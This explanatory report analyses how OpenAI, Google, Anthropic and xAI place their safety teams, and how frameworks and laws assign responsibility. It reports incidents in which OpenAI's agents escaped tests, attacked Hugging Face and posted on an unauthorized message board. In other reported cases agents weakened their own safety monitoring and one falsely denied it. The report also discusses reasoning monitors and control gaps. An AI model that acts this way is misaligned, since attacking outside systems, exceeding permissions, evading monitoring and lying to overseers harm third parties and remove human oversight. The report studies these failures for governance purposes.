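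OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. They interviewed staff, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, and published a 91-page report. This was more access than most outside reviewers in the earlier cases could have expected from a private company. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which excludes the late-May warning, so the main account of the managers' failure comes from OpenAI itself. The World Bank's review of the Uganda road was also internal, but it at least published what individual missions had found and when managers raised the project's rating.

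### The company's argument for integration

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the summer's changes by saying that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards. He expected "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. The Next Web adds its own defense of the company, arguing that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten while the people closest to the models never write the assessments.

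The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It monitored many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such tests.

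Both estimates come from experiments that OpenAI ran afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate how effective the safeguards were. Still, they suggest that the company had useful protections but failed to apply them everywhere. Better coordination between safety staff and researchers could fix such gaps, and a distant central team might have missed this one too.

But in the case of the late-May warning, a team close to the work did notice the agents' behaviour. It lacked either the procedure or the authority to make others respond, and moving safety staff closer to the models would not have fixed this. A person in such a team needs to be able to reach someone who can stop the tests and has no stake in finishing them. NASA tried to create such a role after the Columbia accident with its technical authority. OpenAI's new escalation rules address the same need, though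 the company has not said whether the people who can stop a run are independent of those who want it to continue.

The tests were themselves safety work. OpenAI ran them to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, and it weakened the usual protections to get accurate results. Safety specialists can therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them. OpenAI did not say in its summary which team ran the tests, so it is unclear whether Preparedness was involved.

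### Which failures came before which reorganization

The dates rule out some explanations that link the summer's changes to the attack, though critics of the changes often mention the two together as if one explained the other.

| 2026 | Changes to the safety teams | Incidents and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mission Alignment closes; Scandinaro takes over Preparedness | |
| Late May | | Staff notice agents on an unauthorized message board |
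| July 5–13 | Chen's memo puts safety under Glaese | OpenAI repairs an internal service; agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 19–21 | | OpenAI detects the agents' activity and takes responsibility |
| End of July | Preparedness loses its separate head | |
| Early August | | OpenAI slows work on its next model |
| Early October | Robinson resigns; news emerges of three dismissals | OpenAI shelves the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |

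The change to Preparedness came after the attack and cannot have caused it. The July merger came about six weeks after staff first saw the warning signs, so it did not cause that failure either. The merger may have distracted people during the week of the attack or the days before OpenAI detected it, but no evidence of this has emerged.

Preparedness still had its own head in May, June and most of July, so a specialist unit existed throughout the period when the warning had no effect. This counts against the view that keeping the unit would have been enough. It does not show that the unit was useless, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told Preparedness about the message board.

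The older closures came first. Superalignment had studied how people could control models more capable than themselves, and a larger team with the computing power it was promised might have produced better tools. But OpenAI already had tools that it estimated would have caught the agents, and it had not switched them on. Unclear responsibility is therefore a better explanation than lost research. The 2024 departures may also have contributed by removing senior people who would have insisted on broader monitoring, but this is a guess.

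By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most were from May or June, before the July merger. Publishing them makes the company more accountable. Aid agencies seldom gave outsiders such a list of their failures. But the number depends on what OpenAI detected and chose to disclose, and a rise could mean worse behaviour or better monitoring.

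At least two cases seem to be more recent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI described these cases on October 20. They show that the problem continued after the summer's reorganizations, but not that the reorganizations made it worse.

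### The August slowdown

In early August, OpenAI slowed development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. "Critical" is the highest risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Some safety experts had told the magazine in July that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack might already have reached that level.

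By late August OpenAI had paused some of its training, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said this had delayed its research and cost a good deal. It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt that its policy describes, because the company continued with smaller training runs and said only that its Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Still, OpenAI accepted a real restriction while preparing to sell shares and competing hard with Anthropic. Mainstreaming at the aid agencies led to few decisions this expensive.

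The slowdown came within about two weeks of the change to Preparedness, so it is hard to argue that the change left OpenAI unable to recognize a dangerous model. But the slowdown does not prove that the new arrangement works, because much of the testing presumably began under the old one and the company had just suffered a public embarrassment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not said who made the decision. If Jain's staff insisted on it against the wishes of research managers, they have strong influence. But OpenAI may be less cautious with the next dangerous model if it was Altman who decided, after three weeks of bad publicity.

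A later decision is better evidence for the new arrangement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October after the model failed the company's own safety tests. By then safety had been part of the research department for almost three months. Many of the ethics specialists in the earlier interview studies would have been surprised that a failed test stopped a finished product. But outsiders do not know how close the decision was or who opposed it.

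### Robinson's resignation

On October 3 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because the company was not careful enough. He had worked there for three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 major model launches.

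He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that the failures were getting larger because the systems were becoming more capable. He did not blame the company's organizational structure.

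In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a good example. A limited group of employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to write new tests and improve its monitoring. Trial and error worked as intended here because the company noticed the trouble in time. Robinson was concerned about the case in which the company does not notice in time.

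He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with slow, careful planning and several layers of backup, so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, adds that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wrote that the company was moving too fast to consider major changes, and he thought pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

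His most specific example concerned a training run after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, and the monitoring system raised an alarm, but nothing shut the run down automatically. It continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it. The rule OpenAI announced in August allows 30 minutes for the most severe alerts. It is unclear whether this alarm fell under that rule, but a company that relies on a person to respond needs a backup in case that person is slow.

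Redundant safety checks are useful only if they can fail separately. If the same manager controls the research schedule, the tests and the people who respond to alarms, one bad decision can weaken all three. Two reviewers in the same department may provide only one layer of protection. Robinson's argument therefore supports keeping some safety staff outside the research department, though he did not propose this himself.

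Robinson's essay is the account of someone who had just quit, and he selected its examples, so it should not be read as an evaluation. He described his former colleagues as smart people who worked hard and tried to make good choices. OpenAI responded in a statement to Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The statement did not dispute the example of the training run.

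### The three dismissals

The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. OpenAI had dismissed them. They did not resign in protest, although some coverage combined their story with Robinson's. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), another Chinese report, carries the company's statement that they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information and handled such information outside its approved procedures. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's resignation, reported no connection between the two events.

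What the dismissals mean for researchers' freedom to speak independently depends on what kind of information was involved. If the researchers had copied details of how to build a model, OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary security rule. If they had told outsiders about a danger that managers were ignoring, the company had punished the kind of objection a safety organization is supposed to protect. Achiam, by then a former employee, made roughly this point. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he thought OpenAI had disclosed too little about the alleged misconduct to justify such a serious step.

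Until OpenAI says more, the case should not count as evidence that it fires critics. But the case may still affect the people who remain. A researcher unsure which findings she can share, and with whom, may share nothing, even with colleagues on other teams who need to know.

### The board and the California lawsuit

OpenAI has one safety body outside the chain of command that runs from Jain to Chen. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, has the final say on safety decisions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee on September 9, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He warned at the time of a real risk that AI could escape human control, catastrophically and irreversibly, in the very near future, a warning Robinson quoted in his essay.

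Christiano's expertise should make it harder for managers to reassure the committee with a vague summary. But a part-time committee depends on staff to tell it what is happening. The committee already existed in late May, when the warning about the agents failed to reach even the leaders of the July response. Its value as an independent voice will depend on whether researchers can bring it concerns without first asking Jain, Glaese or Chen. OpenAI will also have to hire an outside auditor under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments it signed in September.

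California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's admission that staff saw warning signs in late May seems likely to feature in the case. If the suit goes forward, the state could seek internal messages and sworn testimony about who knew of the message board, whether anyone told Preparedness, and who allowed the tests to resume in July.

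## Google's responsibility teams, 2024 to 2026

Google mostly moved its specialists in groups, which makes it easier to see what a team gains and loses from its place in a company. At OpenAI, it is hard to tell which change mattered most, because the company closed teams, lost senior staff and changed reporting lines within about two years. Google uses "responsibility" for work ranging from checking products for unfair bias to testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

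### The Responsible Innovation team

Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and gave its Responsible Innovation team the job of applying them. According to 9to5Google, the team ran daily operations and made the first assessment of each project. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technical matters, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

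The reviews had some influence on Google's decisions. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), reviewers could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations or ask for a broader rework. Reviewers worried that Google's first text-to-image models could produce faked photographs, so the company blocked pictures of people even in internal tests. It later allowed pictures of people without realistic faces, and decided not to release one of the models, Imagen, without further safeguards. Google chose these examples itself, and they largely predate the race that followed ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

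That year Google moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity for "more centralized governance". A year later it was already spreading the work out. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company was working to integrate and expand many of its AI Principles operations "across different functions", and that some product areas had developed their own reviews. AI Principles reviews had more than doubled to over 500, or about ten a week.

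In January 2024 Google split up its responsible AI innovation team, which had about 30 members. The team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and 90 percent of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, a larger team in the global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees doubted that Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

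Of Google's three moves, the one into Trust and Safety came closest to distribution, because the specialists no longer had their own leader and joined a unit with wider duties. But Trust and Safety's main job is to prevent harm from Google's products, so its goals were close to theirs. A gender specialist assigned to an aid agency's roads department had much less in common with her new colleagues.

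### Into DeepMind

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced another reorganization in a memo to employees, *Building for our AI future*. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the lab that develops the Gemini models, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Pichai was also moving all the teams that built such models into DeepMind. If the responsibility researchers had stayed in Google Research, they would have been studying models that another division made.

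Pichai added that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. He presumably meant the January split, among other changes. He promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level", but the reorganization's main purpose was to help Google "work better and faster". The researchers gained access to the people building the models and joined an organization under growing pressure to deliver new ones.

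Worried specialists at DeepMind could already turn to several internal bodies. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which assesses research and projects against the AI Principles and advises their teams. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, co-chaired the council. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, led a separate council on extreme risks from future AI systems.

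Google (2026) reports that a separate body, DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases, while other reviews cover the many products that use the models. A council on artificial general intelligence includes members of Alphabet's board. This is a more formal system than most of the ethics specialists in the interview studies had, but outsiders do not know how often the forum has refused a release or whether safety staff can insist on a delay.

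### Out of DeepMind again

On August 5, 2026, Pichai announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would stop running the lab and become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai. Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, discussed science, models and the new jobs but did not mention the responsibility teams.

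The next day, the two DeepMind leaders told staff that several "nontechnical" teams would move from the lab into corporate Google, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to Cai for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026). Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The transfer was due in early September.

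*Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the Journal's Erin Woo had seen the internal email announcing the change. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. If this was one of the teams the leaders had in mind on August 6, "nontechnical" described its work poorly.

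According to Blueprint for Free Speech's fuller account of the Journal's report, *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, team members feared that the move would make their research less independent and weaken their ability to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that the concerns included cybersecurity threats in new models.

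Some staff were so worried that they asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind. They evidently cared more about staying near the models than about staying together. Google refused, which kept the unit whole, at least at first. If Google had agreed, some of these specialists would have become embedded in other teams.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes, saying that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The January 2024 split helps explain this statement, because Trust and Safety was already part of global affairs then. If it still was in 2026, the transfer put Google's two main responsibility groups in the same division, and the 90 people joined a division that does more than lobby.

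Consolidation could also make accountability clearer. Two vice presidents, Laurie Richardson of Trust and Safety and King of DeepMind, introduced Google's annual responsibility report in February 2026 (Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*). With both groups in one division, a single executive could answer for the results, though Google would have to name that executive.

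### The reasons Google gave

| Date | Who moved | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralized governance |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Trust and Safety, in global affairs | More investment in testing, as Pichai wrote in April |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams from Google Research | DeepMind | To be closer to the models |
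| September 2026 | About 90 responsibility staff from DeepMind | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

Each reason is sensible on its own. But in 2024 Google argued that responsibility staff should be close to the people who build models, and in 2026 it argued that they should be close to one another. It has not publicly explained why the earlier argument no longer applied to these 90 people. (It is unclear how many of them had arrived from Google Research in 2024.)

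A possible explanation is that Google divided the work by type of evaluation. Google (2024) distinguishes between "development" and "assurance" evaluations, which take place at different points in a model's development. Developers need test results early and often to improve a model, while a final check on whether it is safe enough benefits from some distance from them. Google could reasonably keep the development tests in DeepMind and do the final checks elsewhere. But the staff who objected thought their work depended on being close to the developers, and Google has not said that it divided the work this way.

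OpenAI had moved its safety staff in the opposite direction less than two months earlier, placing them under its research department. Both companies said their change would improve safety, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of which location works better.

### Access to the models

A team that tests for biological risks needs to know when developers plan to train a new model, what they have changed since the last one, and when an early version is ready to examine. A team inside the lab can learn much of this in ordinary meetings, but a team in another division may not hear about it until someone remembers to tell them or the model is nearly finished.

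Google could reduce this problem with formal rules that give the testers access to every major version of a model, a minimum testing period before release, and the right to present their findings directly to the Launch Review forum. The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that even outside assessors can get employee-like access without joining a lab's chain of command. So the transfer does not have to cut the team off from DeepMind, but it makes such rules much more important.

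A reporting line outside the lab is not enough without this kind of access. The World Bank's senior safeguard advisors had a separate reporting line, but they took no part in supervising the road project in Uganda.

### Distance from deadlines

The best argument for the 2026 move, which Google did not make in its reply, is that DeepMind was under heavy pressure to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* reports that the model had already missed three release deadlines. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Cai reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees in April that the lab had to move faster.

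Kavukcuoglu leads Gemini's development, and since 2025 he has also been responsible for putting Gemini into Google's products. If the responsibility team had stayed in DeepMind, its members would have worked for the person with the most to lose from a delay. In global affairs, their boss does not have to deliver a model. That is a real gain in independence, similar to what NASA wanted when it gave its technical authorities separate funding.

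Google had also been reducing DeepMind's autonomy for years, and three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that the new leadership structure would reduce it further. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. If the engineers were right, staying in DeepMind would not have preserved the independence that the staff wanted to protect.

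A team that works away from deadlines can object more freely, but that distance doesn't oblige anyone to act on its objections. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approved model releases before the transfer. If it still does, the testers now have to persuade a body in a division they have left. Whether they can depends on rules Google has not published, such as any requirement that the forum wait for their results and give written reasons for overruling them.

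### Closeness to politics

Global affairs has its own reasons to dislike some findings. Suppose the team finds that long conversations with Gemini make some lonely users more dependent on it, while policy staff in the same division are telling lawmakers that chatbots need no new restrictions. An executive responsible for both might ask the researchers to wait, run another study or leave out the most quotable sentence. There is no evidence that this has happened at Google. Still, product managers in DeepMind would have had less reason to worry about what lawmakers read.

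This problem probably affects the weapons tests less. Google would gain little by ignoring a sign that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, since the political damage from an attack would be enormous. The risk is greater in what Google tells the public. A vague summary of a worrying result could be convenient for the division, and the testers may have less freedom to give details themselves.

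The move could also have political benefits. Staff who advise governments on AI would be better informed if they worked with the people who test it, and their findings might influence Google's position on a law before the company committed to it. Some specialists in the earlier interview studies found that lawyers could force changes that ethics staff could not. DeepMind had a version of this arrangement, where a vice president, Tom Lue, oversaw the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*.

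Safety staff who stayed inside the lab were also affected by political decisions. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to win the support of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Nolan reports that these efforts failed and that Turner resigned in June.

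Turner was objecting to a contract, not reporting a dangerous test result, so his experience does not show how DeepMind treated its testers. It does suggest that working close to the models gives employees limited influence over company decisions. Turner had access to some of the lab's most senior people, but the decision was about the company's relationship with the government, and neither his objection nor a letter signed by more than 580 employees stopped the deal.

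### Who stayed, and what has happened since

The refused transfers show that at least some research teams related to the group's work stayed in DeepMind. The lab's description of its safety work also lists teams for technical safety, ethics, governance and security. Accounts of the transfer do not mention the technical safety researchers or Legg's council among those who left, so they presumably remained. What happened to the Responsibility and Safety Council is less clear, because one of its two chairs led the lab's responsibility work. If she moved to global affairs and kept her seat, the team has a direct link to the lab's decisions.

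Little is publicly known about how the team has fared since September. Google had begun training Gemini 4 by August, and that model may offer the first evidence. The most useful details would be when the responsibility team first received a version to test, how long it had before the launch, and whether Google changed anything because of the team's findings. The team's size would be much less useful, since all 90 people could keep their jobs and still see each new model too late to affect it.

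## Who must answer for safety under lab frameworks, commitments and law

Google has not published the rules that determine whether its testers can delay a release. Anthropic has published its equivalent, which makes one senior person responsible for the company's policy on catastrophic risk. Elon Musk has defended the opposite arrangement at xAI, in which safety is everyone's job. The European Union, California and the White House have since set out who they expect to answer for safety inside a lab.

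### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, reviews major contracts, and monitors whether the work has enough resources.

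Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects plans to develop or release models. Few specialists in the older cases had comparable powers.

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. His seniority makes him difficult to ignore, but as chief science officer he also has a large part in producing the models he has to approve.

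The policy does not specify whom the officer reports to, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If the officer reports to the chief executive, as a chief science officer normally would, the chief executive may in effect control both approvals.

The board normally learns of their decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Both must approve a risk report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that Anthropic's models would add little to the danger from competitors' models. The exception is sensible because a company in a race will find that argument especially easy to believe.

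The officer's roles could conflict. He proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, interprets it, approves decisions under it, and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by letting staff report anonymously or to an executive who does not work for the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

In 2024 Anthropic admitted that, in its first year under the policy, it had completed some tests three days after a three-month deadline and that other tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is plausible, and few organizations publish their own breaches, but the power to change the rules matters because it lets a company respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

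Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risks of its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its progress on them. The officer has considerable power to enforce the policy, but the policy now contains fewer firm promises.

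Outside checks are growing but still limited. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. Otherwise Anthropic must get such a review only if a report both covers a model that could largely automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

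In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows Anthropic closely and often criticizes it, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not seem to think internal checks are enough either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". He proposes a law covering the whole industry and reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

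### xAI and "everyone's job"

xAI makes the Grok chatbot and has been part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. That month, former employees told The Verge that xAI no longer had a functioning safety organization, and one said Musk associated safety with censorship. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job, and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless units meant to reassure outsiders.

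Some safety departments are weak, and OpenAI's Superalignment team may have been one of them. A company whose engineers can fix a danger as soon as they see it may well be safer than one where a weak department files objections. The US Navy's reactor engineers fix dangers in much this way, but they are independent of managers who have a delivery date to meet. Musk did not describe any such separation at xAI.

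xAI's written policy is less radical than his statement. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This gives the company some internal accountability, although outsiders do not know who the owners are. If an owner also helps to build the model, she may have no colleague whose job is to challenge her judgement.

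An incident at xAI shows the limits of relying on everyone for safety. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization and bypassed the usual review. It promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, which meant assigning part of everyone's job to specialists.

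In January 2026 regulators in several countries began investigating Grok because users had made it produce sexualized pictures of real people, including children. The failure was in product safeguards, which are the safety work best suited to product teams. A separate safety department might not have prevented it, especially if Musk wanted fewer restrictions, as a former employee alleged. But its head could have objected in writing, and investigators could later have requested the objection.

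### The three lines model

The standard way banks divide this work is the three lines model. The managers who run the business are the first line, and they are responsible for the risks it creates. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check both groups and report to the board.

At Tarnbrook, the product manager would be responsible for the risk that a new model helps people break into hospital computers, so he would have to arrange the tests and fix any problems they found. A risk team under another executive would ask whether the tests were hard enough, and would go to the chief executive if the product manager's answer was unconvincing. The auditors might examine ten past launches, find that managers had ignored the risk team's objections in three of them, and tell the board, but they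 would not test the model.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies should use the model. He thinks it could reveal risks that no team covers and make existing safety practices more effective. It could also keep directors from relying only on the executives they are supposed to oversee for information. For example, an auditor at OpenAI might have told the directors about the agents' message board before the July attack.

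Schuett acknowledges that little good evidence shows the model reduces risk. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he adds that auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. But he warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that auditors may be unable to recognize bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, because few auditors know how to judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

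The model has a poor record in banking, the industry with the most experience of it. Many British banks used it before the financial crisis of 2008. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers that investigated the industry, concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in business, and that much of the system had become box-ticking.

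A lender may approve a doubtful loan expecting the risk department to review it later, while the risk department assumes that the lender, who owns the risk, has checked the borrower carefully. If the loan fails, each can blame the other. The Commission's earlier report examined HBOS, a bank with weak risk staff that collapsed in 2008. Its central risk function had lower status than the divisions it was supposed to control.

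The Commission wanted specialists with more authority and senior bankers with clearly assigned personal responsibilities, rather than making risk everyone's job. Since 2016 British regulators have required banks to state in writing what each senior manager answers for, and can fine those managers personally. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 over his attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. An AI company that adopted the three lines without similar personal accountability would be copying the version that failed in banking.

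### What each set of rules requires

Three sets of rules now affect how AI companies divide responsibility for safety: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Binding law | Voluntary |
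| Would a fully distributed arrangement comply? | Almost certainly not | Possibly | No |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | California's attorney general | Auditors hired by the company, and its board |
| What can follow a breach | If the company has broken the law itself, a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No legal penalty |

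### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm such as a major cyberattack. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

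That chapter covers internal responsibility. A company that signs it must define who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the owners, and who gives the board assurance that the system works. These are essentially the three lines with the board above them. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so it would have to keep a promise like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team.

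Companies can adapt the structure to their size and organization, but the Code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume sufficient. A board committee oversees the risk, and executives such as the head of research own it. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance.

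If xAI really makes safety everyone's job without assigning it to anyone in particular, it does not meet these terms. Its risk owners would cover only part of what the Code requires. Anthropic could also have difficulty if its monitoring executive were a chief science officer who runs research. OpenAI could too, because its safety teams report to the research department. Either company could fix this by giving the monitoring role to another executive, or could try to show that its own structure works equally well.

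The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it does not have to rely on a company's description of its own structure. But departing from the Code is not itself an offence. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, and the company could argue that it had managed the risk another way. Meta, which did not sign the Code, has the same legal duties.

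### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, regulates what developers disclose more than how they organize. Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Part of the framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The law does not require a safety officer, a separate team or an independent auditor.

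A company could therefore make every engineer responsible for safety and still comply with the law, provided that it described this arrangement truthfully, explained how it worked in practice, and followed it. A vague description would give the attorney general less to enforce, so a company that promises an independent officer with a veto takes on more legal risk than one that promises a culture of responsibility. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to make vaguer promises.

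Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how far a company's public claims can differ from its practice.

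SB 53's whistleblower protections are its strongest support for employees who raise concerns independently. A company may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with the power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

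These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and distributing safety work makes it harder to tell who those employees are. Tarnbrook's 40 safety specialists would clearly qualify. If the company abolished their posts and made safety everyone's job, all 1,000 employees might claim protection. The company might reply that a sentence in every job description does not make an ordinary programmer responsible for catastrophic risk. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but an engineer who reported something dangerous but legal could not be sure that a court would read the definition to include them.

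### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the Accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, with Musk signing for xAI.

The Accord resembles the three lines model. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must have controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems. It must empower an internal team to make sure these controls work and any problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess the controls, and an independent board committee must receive reports from everyone involved.

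A fully distributed arrangement would not comply with the Accord, which requires an internal team. Musk thus agreed to create one about seven months after dismissing safety departments as powerless. However, the Accord would still allow a powerless team, since its terms do not cover the team's size, whom it reports to, or whether it can delay a release.

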